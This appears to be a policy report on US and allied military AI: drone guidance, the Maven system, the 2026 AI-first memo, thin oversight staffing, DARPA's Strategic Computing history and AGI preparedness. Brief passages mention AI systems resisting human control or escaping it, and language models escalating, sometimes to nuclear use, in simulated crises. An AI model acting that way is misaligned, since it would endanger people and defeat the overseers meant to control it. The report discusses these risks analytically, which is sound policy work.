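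Bondar's figures are broad ranges and don't come from a controlled trial. Pilots may also save AI-guided drones for targets that the software can follow easily, such as a vehicle on an open road. A drone can avoid jamming without AI by trailing a fibre-optic cable back to its pilot. Both sides use such drones, so a fair estimate of what AI adds would compare AI-guided drones with both fibre-optic drones and jammed radio-controlled ones.

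The human still chooses the target here. Drones that find and choose their own targets are much harder to build, and Manson reported that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the American drones. Developers gave Maven's algorithms a huge collection of images of Chinese ships, and the software could sometimes recognise a destroyer. But the algorithms were delivered late and were hard to fit to many kinds of drone, and some companies preferred their own. In a separate test, an uncrewed boat accidentally switched into autonomous mode while being towed, threw the captain of the towing boat into the water and turned towards him. The evidence for fielding AI that follows a chosen target is therefore much stronger than for AI that selects one.

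### The push for speed in 2026

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the whole department to become an "AI-first" force. The strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with one leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months.

| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat | Have elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
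| Agent Network | Combat | Develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Combat | Speed up AI-based simulation and connect it more closely to development and operations |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure", which the memo leaves unexplained |
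| GenAI.mil | Administration | Give three million staff access to leading commercial models |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | Work out how to build and use AI agents for office work |

All seven projects belong to the near-term track, and none is for AGI research. The memo also calls for the newest commercial models to be in service within 30 days of public release. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fast fielding, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth reasoned that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system does what people want.

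GenAI.mil has spread fastest. The Department of War announced in February 2026, about two months after the launch, that more than a million people had used it. That is about a third of the workforce, though the count includes anyone who tried it once. The department's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* had earlier named Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the platform's models.

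Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that a report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours could take five with AI (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020. If AI saved 195 hours on each, it would save 273,000 hours in total, or roughly a year of full-time work for 150 people. That is worth having but tiny for a workforce of three million, and the five hours have to include checking a draft that may contain invented facts.

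The March 9 order to make Maven a program of record gave it a permanent place in the budget and moved its oversight to Stanley's office. The Pentagon then asked for $2.3 billion in fiscal year 2027 for Maven and a second battle-management system, the Joint Fires Network. CSIS gives only the combined figure, not Maven's share. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had more than 100,000 users by September, up from just over 20,000 in May 2025. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). People now use it for logistics and budgeting too.

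Under the memo, the Pentagon would decide mainly by usage and "mission impact" which AI tools to keep paying for. The department can easily count usage, but it has struggled before to measure impact. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon still wasn't tracking progress towards concrete goals in its wider plan to connect the services' sensors and weapons. Maven is now central to that plan. If officials rely on usage instead of impact, they will reward the tools that people open most often, whether or not those tools improve decisions.

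### Mistakes, and the people who check for them

On the night of February 2, 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres from a parked car, and the military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. Central Command's chief technology officer said in February that computer vision had helped find the targets that night. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the officer had described. So nobody can say whether an algorithm contributed to al-Rawi's death. If Central Command recorded which strikes used AI, it could compare their error rate with that of other strikes, the comparison that supporters of faster fielding most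 need.

The deadliest known error of the Iran campaign was a strike on a primary school in Minab on the first day, which killed more than 170 people, most of them students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US officials told *The New York Times* an investigation had found the United States responsible. The cause of the error is hard to trace. Breaking Defense cites reports that blame outdated intelligence, and notes that armies made such mistakes long before AI. There is no public evidence that Maven selected the school. But if the cause was an old record, better image recognition would not necessarily have helped, and faster processing would have left less time to catch the mistake.

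Israel's experience in Gaza gives a better idea of how errors add up. At one stage, the Lavender database marked 37,000 people as potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas. An Israeli intelligence source described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". *+972 Magazine*, which revealed the system in 2024, reported that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli army says Lavender is only a tool for cross-checking intelligence.

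As the Pentagon fielded AI faster, it had fewer people to check it. The office that oversees its responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, which reported on a GAO review that October. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counted 378 reported uses of AI in the department at the time. Three people could not check them all, and the services, which carry out most of the work themselves, also have gaps. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said that none of the project's requirements matched the department's own principles for responsible AI, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the results, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).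 Ten projects are too few to give a rate for all 378, but they show that projects can go ahead without these basic checks.

The office that independently tests weapons has shrunk as well. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and projected savings of $300 million a year. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that staffing has since partly recovered. Legis1 reports that the changes affected oversight of 173 weapon programmes, most of which would need testing whether or not they used AI.

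### Is waiting safer?

Critics conclude that the Pentagon is fielding AI faster than it can find out whether the AI works. Supporters of speed reply that delay also leads to deaths. Soldiers in Afghanistan told Manson that Palantir's software, which tracked where earlier incidents had happened, had saved their lives. Stanley argues that humans and machines both make mistakes when working alone, so a team in which each checks the other should make fewer.

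Another argument for fielding AI now is deterrence. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, has talked of using large numbers of autonomous and other craft to hold off a Chinese invasion of Taiwan for a month while other forces arrive and diplomats work. The plan can deter China only if the craft exist before a crisis and China believes they would work. Slow fielding makes it less likely that they will be ready in time, but poor testing gives China more reason to doubt them.

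Asked whether the military was adopting AI too fast or too slowly, Manson said both could be true. She said some service members were furious that they had to lock away their iPhones and use something much worse at work. She also said the public had too few examples to know when an algorithm was reliable.

Testing doesn't always slow adoption, either. The Pentagon originally presented its responsible-AI policy as a way to speed adoption up, because people hesitate to use a system they don't trust. In Somalia, for example, the analysts got their algorithm early, found it useless and dropped it, and the team had to win them back. In Scarlet Dragon, soldiers tested and improved the software in the same 90-day cycle, so the tests took little time away from fielding. That approach suits exercises, where a wrong box harms no one. It would be much harder to justify in a real campaign, where a fault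 may not be noticed until a civilian has been killed.

How much testing a system needs should depend on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. An official can correct a bad draft of a report to Congress, and a drone that loses track of its target tank wastes a cheap airframe, but nobody can undo a strike on a school. The January memo gives little weight to this difference. Its 30-day target for new models applies to both an office assistant and a tool for planning strikes.

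## Should a military do general-intelligence research itself?

From 1983 to 1993, the US military tried to create intelligent machines and field the early results through a DARPA programme called Strategic Computing. It paid for research on machine intelligence, as well as a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and software to help admirals manage a fleet. The programme is the best precedent for the two-track argument. It also bears on the premise that a country can't risk starting late on AGI, because the same fear helped the programme get funded. Japan had announced a government project, the Fifth Generation, to build computers for AI, and many in Congress thought it would overtake the American industry.

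DARPA spent just over $1 billion (nearly $3 billion today) on the programme, on top of its ordinary computing budget. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, conclude that it never achieved machine intelligence, though several of its parts did well. DARPA commissioned their history but later withdrew its support, because a new office director thought a favourable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. The historians never got full access to DARPA's files, but they found better papers that people who had worked there kept at home.

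### How Strategic Computing worked

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured the programme as a pyramid. Better chips would make faster computers possible, and these would run better software for seeing, understanding speech and reasoning. Together, these pieces would form an intelligent machine. Kahn thought research was unpredictable and wanted to move money to whatever was working. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to sell the programme to Congress and the armed services. He believed they would pay only for products, so he insisted on applications and a timetable.

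Clint Kelly, a DARPA manager, helped choose the applications. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the applications had to suit what Kahn's research seemed likely to produce and also interest the military services. Each was meant to appeal to a different service.

| Application | Service | Intended job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
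| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Army | Drive itself on roads, then across country | Reached 20 km/h on a test road in 1987; DARPA cancelled it in 1988 |
| Pilot's Associate | Air Force | Help a fighter pilot follow events and plan | Two industrial teams built prototypes, but the programme never delivered a working assistant |
| Naval battle management | Navy | Track the readiness of ships and help plan operations | Pacific Fleet staff were using part of it routinely by 1987 |

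The applications could use the research only if the research came first. DARPA started both together, but slow contracting often delayed the research until after work on the applications had begun. Martin Marietta was already assembling the land vehicle when Carnegie Mellon University signed its contract for computer vision in January 1985. MIT signed that August, three months after the vehicle's first demonstration.

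### The vehicle and its demonstrations

The Autonomous Land Vehicle was a fibreglass box on eight wheels, about three metres high, with a video camera on top. One program looked for the edges of the road in each picture and calculated a line down the middle. A second compared that line with earlier ones and, if it looked wrong, replaced it with a guess from stored data. A third worked out how far the vehicle had strayed from the line and steered it back.

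In May 1985 the vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. DARPA said this was 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before. The agency had added this demonstration six months before the first one in the plan, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. Martin Marietta had no time to risk using experimental components, so it bought most of the parts off the shelf.

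Detecting the road was much harder than expected. The software made mistakes when there were shadows, asphalt patches, dirt tracked onto the road by heavy vehicles, or low autumn sun glittering on polished pebbles in the tarmac. One road-following method worked in the laboratory, but on the test track it sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. Its replacement was fast but assumed that the ground was perfectly flat.

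Roland and Shiman call what followed "the tyranny of the demonstration". DARPA wanted the vehicle to go faster at each demonstration, so Martin Marietta neglected research best done at low speed, such as better ways to separate road from not-road in an image. Its engineers ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration. The vehicle was also supposed to be a shared test bed where university researchers could try risky ideas, but it was seldom free. Carnegie Mellon ended up converting a Chevrolet van into its own test vehicle, Navlab, where experiments could fail without journalists present.

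The land vehicle did improve. In the summer of 1987 it chose a route from a digital map and drove it across open country, avoiding gullies and bushes. That November it averaged 14 km/h on the road, 4 km/h more than the target, and steered around plastic dustbins. A review panel visited the next day. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers but told DARPA that the programme was "too much demo-driven" and that the engineers spent much of their effort shopping for existing techniques. DARPA dropped the milestones and cancelled the vehicle a few months later. The first phase had cost more than $13 million. The army had never asked for a robot vehicle, and one officer complained that this one would be an easy target because it was so big, slow and white.

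Demonstrations can still help research. Researchers learned about the pebbles only because of the test track. DARPA returned to self-driving in 2004 with a race across the Mojave Desert and a cash prize for the winner. No vehicle finished, and the best went less than eight miles. Eighteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. The race was also a public demonstration, but most of the teams could choose their own methods and could fail without putting DARPA's budget at risk. Martin Marietta, by contrast, had to pass a demonstration every few months or endanger the whole programme.

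### The navy's software

The naval programme went better, largely because the navy wanted it. DARPA installed the computers at Pacific Fleet headquarters in Pearl Harbor and had the staff there try each version. One part, FRESH, monitored ships' readiness and helped decide which should take on a new assignment. By 1987 it could do in 90 minutes what took the staff 15 hours. FRESH was plainly narrow AI. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules its designers have collected from human specialists.

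Carnegie Mellon researchers developing the software for a second naval system, which DARPA tested aboard the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*, ran into a problem that any military AGI laboratory would face. Much of the knowledge the software relied on was secret, and the researchers neither had security clearances nor wanted them, so they had to work with invented data. When the navy returned a version for improvement, it first removed everything classified, so the researchers couldn't see what information the navy had added or how the system was using it. DARPA could have hired only people with clearances, but it would then have lost many of the best researchers.

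The Pilot's Associate falls somewhere in between. The air force supervised the work closely, and the two industrial teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell, paid half the cost because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the next fighter. Some of the programme's speech-recognition research reached the Pilot's Associate, but much of the other software was immature, and the air force's willingness to use it could not make up for that.

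DARPA's best-known success from the end of this period, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), was narrower still. US planners used it during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 to work out how to move forces to Saudi Arabia. DART could schedule up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time, and find clashes such as two units needing the same aircraft. Plans that had taken weeks to produce now took hours. DARPA later said that the savings had more than repaid everything it had spent on AI in thirty years. This is DARPA's own estimate, and it depends heavily on assumptions about how badly the planners would have done without DART. Even so, DART shows that long-term research can pay for itself through a product nobody had in mind at the start.

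### How far the precedent goes

One programme can't show that military research on general intelligence always fails, and Strategic Computing was badly run in ways that a successor could avoid. Kahn, Cooper and the manager they had hired to reconcile their plans all left in 1985. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long. Because of budget cuts in 1986 and 1987, some of the applications never received the advanced computers designed for them. The programme was also limited by the hardware of its time. It aimed for computers that could run ten billion instructions per second, which a phone now exceeds.

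The choice of method is more worrying, because good management might not have fixed it. DARPA bet heavily on expert systems and discounted neural networks. In the early 1990s a Carnegie Mellon successor to Navlab, built on an army truck, used neural networks and drove at up to 62 miles an hour. JASON's sponsors made a similar mistake in 2016. A military can hedge by funding several approaches, but then the pieces may not fit together, as happened with Kahn's pyramid.

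Roland and Shiman think an agency doing research this basic should aim for a broad range of capabilities and leave it to others to combine them. Strategic Computing was good at producing capabilities. It advanced speech recognition and computers that use many processors at once, and by 1988 it had helped about 100 people earn doctorates in computer science. Much of this benefited American industry as a whole, and the military benefited later as a customer.

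Japan's early start with the Fifth Generation project did not give it a lasting advantage. The project improved Japan's computing infrastructure, but the United States' lead in AI grew during the decade. Strategic Computing deserves some of the credit, along with many other public and private efforts, though some of the program's supporters thought Japan had been heading in the wrong direction anyway. This is only weak evidence about AGI, since neither country came close to it, but it should make officials cautious about treating a rival's announcement as proof that they are falling behind.

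### A state project to build AGI

The most ambitious option today is a national project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The government would offer multiyear contracts to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military procurement. The companies would do most of the work, with the state paying for it and setting the goal.

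The wartime comparison gives a rough idea of the cost. In its most expensive year the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of US economic output. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1,072.7 billion for defence, which it puts at 3.22 percent of output. The same effort today would therefore cost about:

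$1,072.7 billion × (0.4 ÷ 3.22) ≈ $133 billion a year

That is an eighth of the defence bill. The country could afford it, but it wouldn't dominate the field as the wartime project did. Early in 2026 Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, much of it for AI and some for warehouses and satellites. Other companies are building on a similar scale. At that rate Amazon spends more in a week than Strategic Computing cost in total, adjusted for inflation. The $2.3 billion the Pentagon requested for Maven and the Joint Fires Network in 2027 is about 1 percent of Amazon's figure.

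The gap in computing power is also large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80 percent of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers, up from 40 percent in 2019. The US government's most powerful machine at the time, El Capitan, had 22 percent of the AI performance of Colossus, xAI's computer in Memphis. The government uses El Capitan mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, so AGI researchers could not simply take it over. The Energy Department has since announced a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but it is for science, and Nvidia and Oracle are helping to build it.

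A state project would compete with AI companies for chips and people, and might slow the companies down. The Manhattan Project had no commercial competitor. Its physicists also knew what they were trying to make, and could tell from a single test in New Mexico that they had succeeded. Because people disagree about what counts as AGI, officials could argue for years about whether an AGI project had finished.

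Security is the best reason for the state to take charge. A government laboratory could keep its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on isolated machines, vet everyone with access and decide who may use the model. Companies find this harder because they have to sell to the public. But secrecy would repeat Carnegie Mellon's problem on a much larger scale, since many leading researchers are foreign citizens or would refuse to work in secret. A visible national project may also alarm rivals.

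### Research in areas that companies neglect

A small research portfolio avoids most of these costs. It would study questions that matter more to armed forces than to companies, rather than compete to train the largest model. A company selling an office assistant has little reason to find out whether it still works on a ship that has lost its satellite link, and few of its customers face an enemy trying to corrupt the data.

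DARPA already does research of this kind. In 2018 it announced more than $2 billion for a campaign called AI Next, which included work on making AI more robust and better at explaining its decisions. This was about twice the nominal budget of Strategic Computing, to be spent in half the time. Some of the research would be useful for AGI if it came, and much of it would be useful regardless.

Findings from a small portfolio may apply only to small models. A method for detecting deception in a model that fits on one computer might fail on a model that needs a data centre. Military researchers therefore need access to the best commercial models, ideally including their internal workings, which companies guard closely. Without that access, they risk spending years on systems that nobody would deploy.

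Buying from companies is the default. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Even if it spends the full $800 million, it will benefit from research that cost the companies many times as much. It can also change supplier when another model becomes better, whereas a state laboratory that had picked the wrong method would be stuck with it. But the buyer depends on firms whose priorities and terms it doesn't control, and it learns about a new capability only when a supplier chooses to reveal it. Learning late hardly matters for a narrow tool, but a few months' warning of a system that could change the military balance could be very valuable.

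### Preparing without building

RAND's case for preparing rests on five problems that AGI might cause, which Jim Mitre described in his Senate testimony. AGI might provide a "wonder weapon", for example by finding a way to disable an enemy's forces in a surprise cyberattack. A broader shift in power could come more slowly, if one country used AGI to make its economy and armed forces much more productive. AGI could also help people without specialist training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. It might act on goals of its own and resist human control. Finally, the pursuit of AGI could cause instability even if nobody succeeded, because governments might act on what they feared a rival was about to achieve.

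Owning an AGI would help a country most against a rival's wonder weapon, but even then a good defence might depend more on patched software and dispersed forces. To gain from a shift in power, a country has to adopt the technology widely, whoever invented it. Stopping amateurs from making pathogens requires disease surveillance, stocks of protective equipment and controls on DNA synthesis. An AGI that escaped control would endanger the country that built it as well as everyone else, so building one sooner could make this problem worse. Reducing instability requires intelligence about rivals and ways to talk to them in a crisis.

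One can accept that AGI may be very important without concluding that the military should build it. The case for building it is strongest if the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting lead and no company would give the government access in time. DeepSeek's quick imitation of OpenAI's reasoning model counts against a lasting lead, but an AGI that could improve itself might stay ahead of imitators in a way no earlier model has. That possibility is a reason to watch for signs of self-improvement and plan for it, which takes far fewer people than a national laboratory.

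### What Congress has ordered

Congress has so far chosen planning over research. Section 1535 of the defence act for 2026 created the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee but gave it no money for research. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed a similar committee in July 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025). The final law covers advanced AI more broadly and, as Lawfare points out, doesn't define AGI.

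Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Its members also include the service chiefs' deputies, four under secretaries and the Pentagon's AI chief. The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, study whether adversaries are pursuing it, and develop ways to defend against its use. It must also work out how AGI would affect commanders, including whether humans could override it, and set measurable goals to guide spending.

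The list of technologies is sensibly wide. Besides today's leading models, it includes ideas from cognitive science and neuromorphic computing, which imitates the brain's structure in hardware. Strategic Computing might have taken neural networks more seriously if someone had been assigned to look beyond its chosen methods.

It is less clear that the committee's members are the right people to do the forecasting. Unlike a group of specialists, they have the authority to move money between services, but they are among the busiest officials in the Pentagon. The law requires them to meet at least once every three months, so they could comply by meeting three or four times between the April 2026 deadline for setting up the committee and the January 2027 deadline for its report. Staff will do most of the analysis, but the law barely mentions them.

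The Pentagon has to publish the unclassified part of the report, but it doesn't have to announce the meetings, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee has kept to the schedule. The committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027, which leaves it eleven months after the report to act on its own advice.

Separate sections of the same act deal with models already in use. LawAI's *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA* lists provisions for assessing AI models and securing the AI systems the Pentagon buys.

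Some members wanted the 2027 act to go further. In March 2026 the veterans' group With Honor listed two requests on AGI in its *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026). One would make the Pentagon's AI chief responsible for addressing AGI threats, and the other would add China's progress towards AGI to the annual report on Chinese military power. In June Representative Pat Harrigan offered a much more detailed plan in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would create an AGI Preparedness Initiative to run wargames, write crisis plans and work out how to protect model weights from foreign spies. For the most dangerous systems, officials would consider borrowing from the rules that keep nuclear weapon designs secret.

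Harrigan's amendment defines AGI by expert-level performance in a wide range of fields, most of them dangerous, including cyberattack, persuasion, self-improvement and weapons of mass destruction. This definition is useful for a defence ministry because a system could meet it while still being poor at ordinary office work, and the ministry would need to act anyway. The amendment also calls for the Pentagon to study whether to run its own secure AGI project, which would keep the commission's idea under consideration without committing to it.

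Staffing is the most practical part of the plan. At least half of the initiative's technical staff would need a graduate education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and staff would spend periods of 90 days or more at leading AI laboratories. These are good rules, but the Pentagon may struggle to follow them, since its responsible-AI office couldn't fill even ten posts.

The December 8 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists no section on AGI preparedness in its research title, where Harrigan wanted to put one. The text may still address AGI elsewhere, since the fiscal year 2026 act did so in a later title. The research title does include a change to JASON's advisory role.

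### What is left for Britain and India

A middle power has fewer choices. Britain's Isambard-AI, a £225 million public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, while Colossus had about 200,000 in 2025. India approved a national AI mission in 2024 with about $1.25 billion over five years, and has since made about 38,000 chips available to its companies and researchers at subsidised prices. That is a substantial effort, but it has to serve a whole economy. India's Defence AI Project Agency has had about $12 million a year for projects. Neither country could plausibly win a race to AGI on these budgets, and a military programme that tried would take money that both need for drones and ammunition.

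Britain has specialised in testing. In 2023 it set up what is now the AI Security Institute to study the most capable models, and American companies have let the institute examine some of them before release. In late 2024 it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI jointly with its US counterpart. Although the institute is a civilian body, it gives ministers early information about what new models can do in fields such as cyberattack and biology. Britain therefore gets much of the warning that a national AGI programme would provide, at a tiny fraction of the cost. This arrangement depends on companies continuing to cooperate, and a company may share less about a model that it or Washington regards as a military secret.

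India is in a harder position because it buys arms from Russia, France, Israel and the United States and avoids relying on any one of them. Using a model that runs on a foreign company's servers would go against that policy. India can instead download open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights, and run them on its own networks, where the supplier can't switch them off. But some of the best, including DeepSeek's, come from China, with which India has a border dispute, so the army would have good reason to worry about hidden flaws. Open models from American or French companies are safer politically but may be less capable.

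India is also paying companies such as Sarvam AI to train models on Indian languages. These models won't be AGI, but the work gives India engineers who know how to train and inspect a large model, and the armed forces will need those engineers whichever model they use. Vikramaditya proposes building data standards and networks now, which fits this approach well because India would need both to use an AGI from abroad.

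## Can the two tracks be kept apart?

A military can largely keep the near-term and long-term tracks separate when a system does one job with its own small model, but this is much harder when a tool runs on the same models companies are trying to develop into AGI. India's military, for example, might download an open-weight model and turn it into a tool for its staff. It would then be using a general-purpose model without having done any research on general intelligence, and the tool would probably improve when the developer released a better model.

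### How a general model becomes a military tool

A language model learns language and most of its general knowledge during pre-training, when it is trained to predict text. The developer then usually trains it further on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it more helpful and teaches it to refuse some requests.

At this point the model has no information about any particular command's plans. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a hypothetical staff officer at US European Command who gives a model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter Russia. The command could prepare the model for that job in several ways. The cheapest is prompting, in which someone writes instructions that go in front of every request, such as a reminder to weigh the risk of escalation. Retrieval adds a search step, in which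 software finds relevant passages in the command's own documents and pastes them into the prompt. Both leave the model itself unchanged, whereas fine-tuning trains it further on labelled examples from the new field, such as old requests paired with answers that planners liked. A contractor can also connect the model to other software, so that it can query a database of units or draw on a map.

All of this costs far less than pre-training, so few armed forces would train a large model from scratch. Reuse also predates today's language models. In 2017 JASON pointed out that the Pentagon could take free public image-recognition networks and retrain only the top few layers on its own pictures.

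### What the tracks share, layer by layer

Training a frontier model and serving it to thousands of staff take the same kind of data-centre chip, so a military with its own data centre would have to divide its chips between the two tracks. Danzig answered this worry by arguing that running a model takes much less computing power than training one. His argument has weakened since 2024, when developers showed that models do better on hard problems if they spend longer on each answer, which takes more computing power. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, leaves open whether computing power will become a decisive resource for national power. Drones don't compete for data-centre chips, because each carries a small chip of its own.

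The tracks differ much more in their data. Companies pre-train their models largely on public material. A near-term tool needs thermal images, intelligence reports and old operation orders, which AGI researchers can mostly do without. A military can keep this data on its own network. Retrieval leaves the documents outside the model, so an administrator can cut off access at any time. Fine-tuning is riskier because a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, so a command would have to guard a model fine-tuned on secret documents as closely as the documents themselves.

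Whether the tracks share a model depends on the tool. A drone's tracker has its own model, while an office assistant usually runs on one whose developer hopes to turn its successors into AGI. The Maven Smart System has used both kinds. It has its own vision models, but Central Command also used Claude through it, as *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) notes.

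A layer of software connects the model to maps, databases and weapons. Most of this work is specific to the job and doesn't help AGI researchers, who don't need, for example, a link to an artillery battery. The exception is software that lets a model carry out a long series of steps, keep notes and check its own results. This is useful for battle plans and almost any other task, so improvements made for one track will help the other.

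The users are the easiest to keep apart, because pilots and planners have little to do with researchers. Testers are harder to separate, because few of them understand large models well, and a ministry that can't fill its testing posts for one track will have to share the same people between two.

### A drone and a planning staff

Suppose an army wants a drone that can keep following a vehicle after jamming cuts the radio link. Its engineers start with a public image network, retrain the top layers on pictures of vehicles from above, and shrink the result to fit the drone's chip. JASON described a network called SqueezeNet that matched AlexNet, the winner of a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012. After compression, SqueezeNet took up 470 kilobytes, about a five-hundredth of AlexNet's 240 megabytes. The army tests its own network, freezes it and loads it onto thousands of drones.

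A later breakthrough in general AI doesn't change the tracking software on drones already in the field. That software may follow the wrong truck, which is a serious error, but it can't recommend attacking a different country. Testers know which target it should follow, so they can count its errors.

The separation isn't complete, because the engineers may well have used a general-purpose model to write code or label pictures. It also lasts only as long as the job stays narrow. If the army later wants to tell the drone in words to ignore the ambulance and follow whichever truck seems to be carrying the commander, its engineers will probably use a general model.

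A planning assistant is general from the start. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project, has tried AI agents at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises results from it and says that agents can cut planning time by 36 percent. The figure is a sales claim and doesn't measure the quality of the plans.

Scale AI researchers also helped to produce *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which measures the quality of AI models' mission analysis. This is the first analytical job in US military planning, in which a staff works out what its orders require before anyone proposes a plan. Twenty models worked on ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents that were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, and another AI model graded more than 1,000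 briefs against them. On a sample of the grading, that model agreed with four human planners about as often as the planners agreed with one another.

The best model met 62 percent of the requirements. Across the main group of models, the pass rate was 58 percent for facts that a single document stated outright and 33 percent for judgements that a planner would have to infer. Most failures were omissions. One packet named seven partner governments in a table, and Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times in its brief but wrote only "willing regional partners". An officer in a hurry could easily miss the omission, because nothing in the brief is false. Human staffs also leave things out, but none wrote briefs for comparison, so it is hard to say how bad 62 percent is.

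The scores suggest that a planning assistant improves as general AI improves. GPT-6 Astra beat the older GPT-5.4 by 0.115 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. The stronger Claude and DeepSeek models also beat weaker models from the same families, though two Gemini models tied. A contractor who swapped GPT-5.4 for GPT-6 Astra would probably improve the assistant without the military doing any research. More computing power helped less reliably. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning effort, the models produced ten to a hundred times as much reasoning text, but their scores changed by at most 0.08 and sometimes fell.

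The assistant also comes with its supplier's restrictions. A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs mid-sentence without explanation, all five on one crisis and four of the five on another. A company may have good reasons to put such a filter in a public product, but a planning staff would discover it in the middle of a crisis.

### OpenAI and JASON on the boundary

Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the boundary between narrow applications, such as image recognition, and general systems was "increasingly blurring as specialized functions yield to more general systems". They explain that until about 2016, deep learning could master many tasks with measurable success, but each task needed its own system. Large language models then let one system take on many tasks, and developers have kept finding ways to put more human problems into a form a model can learn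 from.

OpenAI sells general models, so it has an interest in telling governments that such models are replacing specialised ones. The drone is a good counterexample, and there will be others wherever electrical power is limited and communication links are unreliable. But the claim looks right for work that is mostly reading, writing and planning.

JASON had made a similar-sounding remark in 2017, that AI's successes kept shifting the boundary between existing AI and AGI and would continue to do so. It gave the example of a street scene with an accordion player. Networks could already identify the people and the instrument, but none could predict whether a passer-by was about to put money in the player's bag. The panel saw "no clear, bright line" between these abilities and thought that enough data on human behaviour might close the gap.

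JASON was describing a change in what people count as general intelligence. The systems themselves stayed separate, so an army that bought a tank detector the year AlphaGo won did not also get a system that could play Go. OpenAI's paper describes shared systems taking over tasks that separate systems used to do. A military can keep its two tracks apart by updating its definitions if only the label changes, but if shared systems take over the tasks, the near-term office ends up buying what the long-term office is supposed to be studying.

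### Language models in simulated crises

People buy a general model because it can respond to situations that nobody planned for. For the same reason, nobody can list in advance all the ways it might respond badly. A military that fields one takes on this unpredictability, whatever the funding programme is called.

Several groups have looked for bad responses by putting language models in charge of countries in imaginary crises. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested escalated to some degree. The escalation was occasionally sudden and in rare cases nuclear. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study of twelve newer models had similar results.

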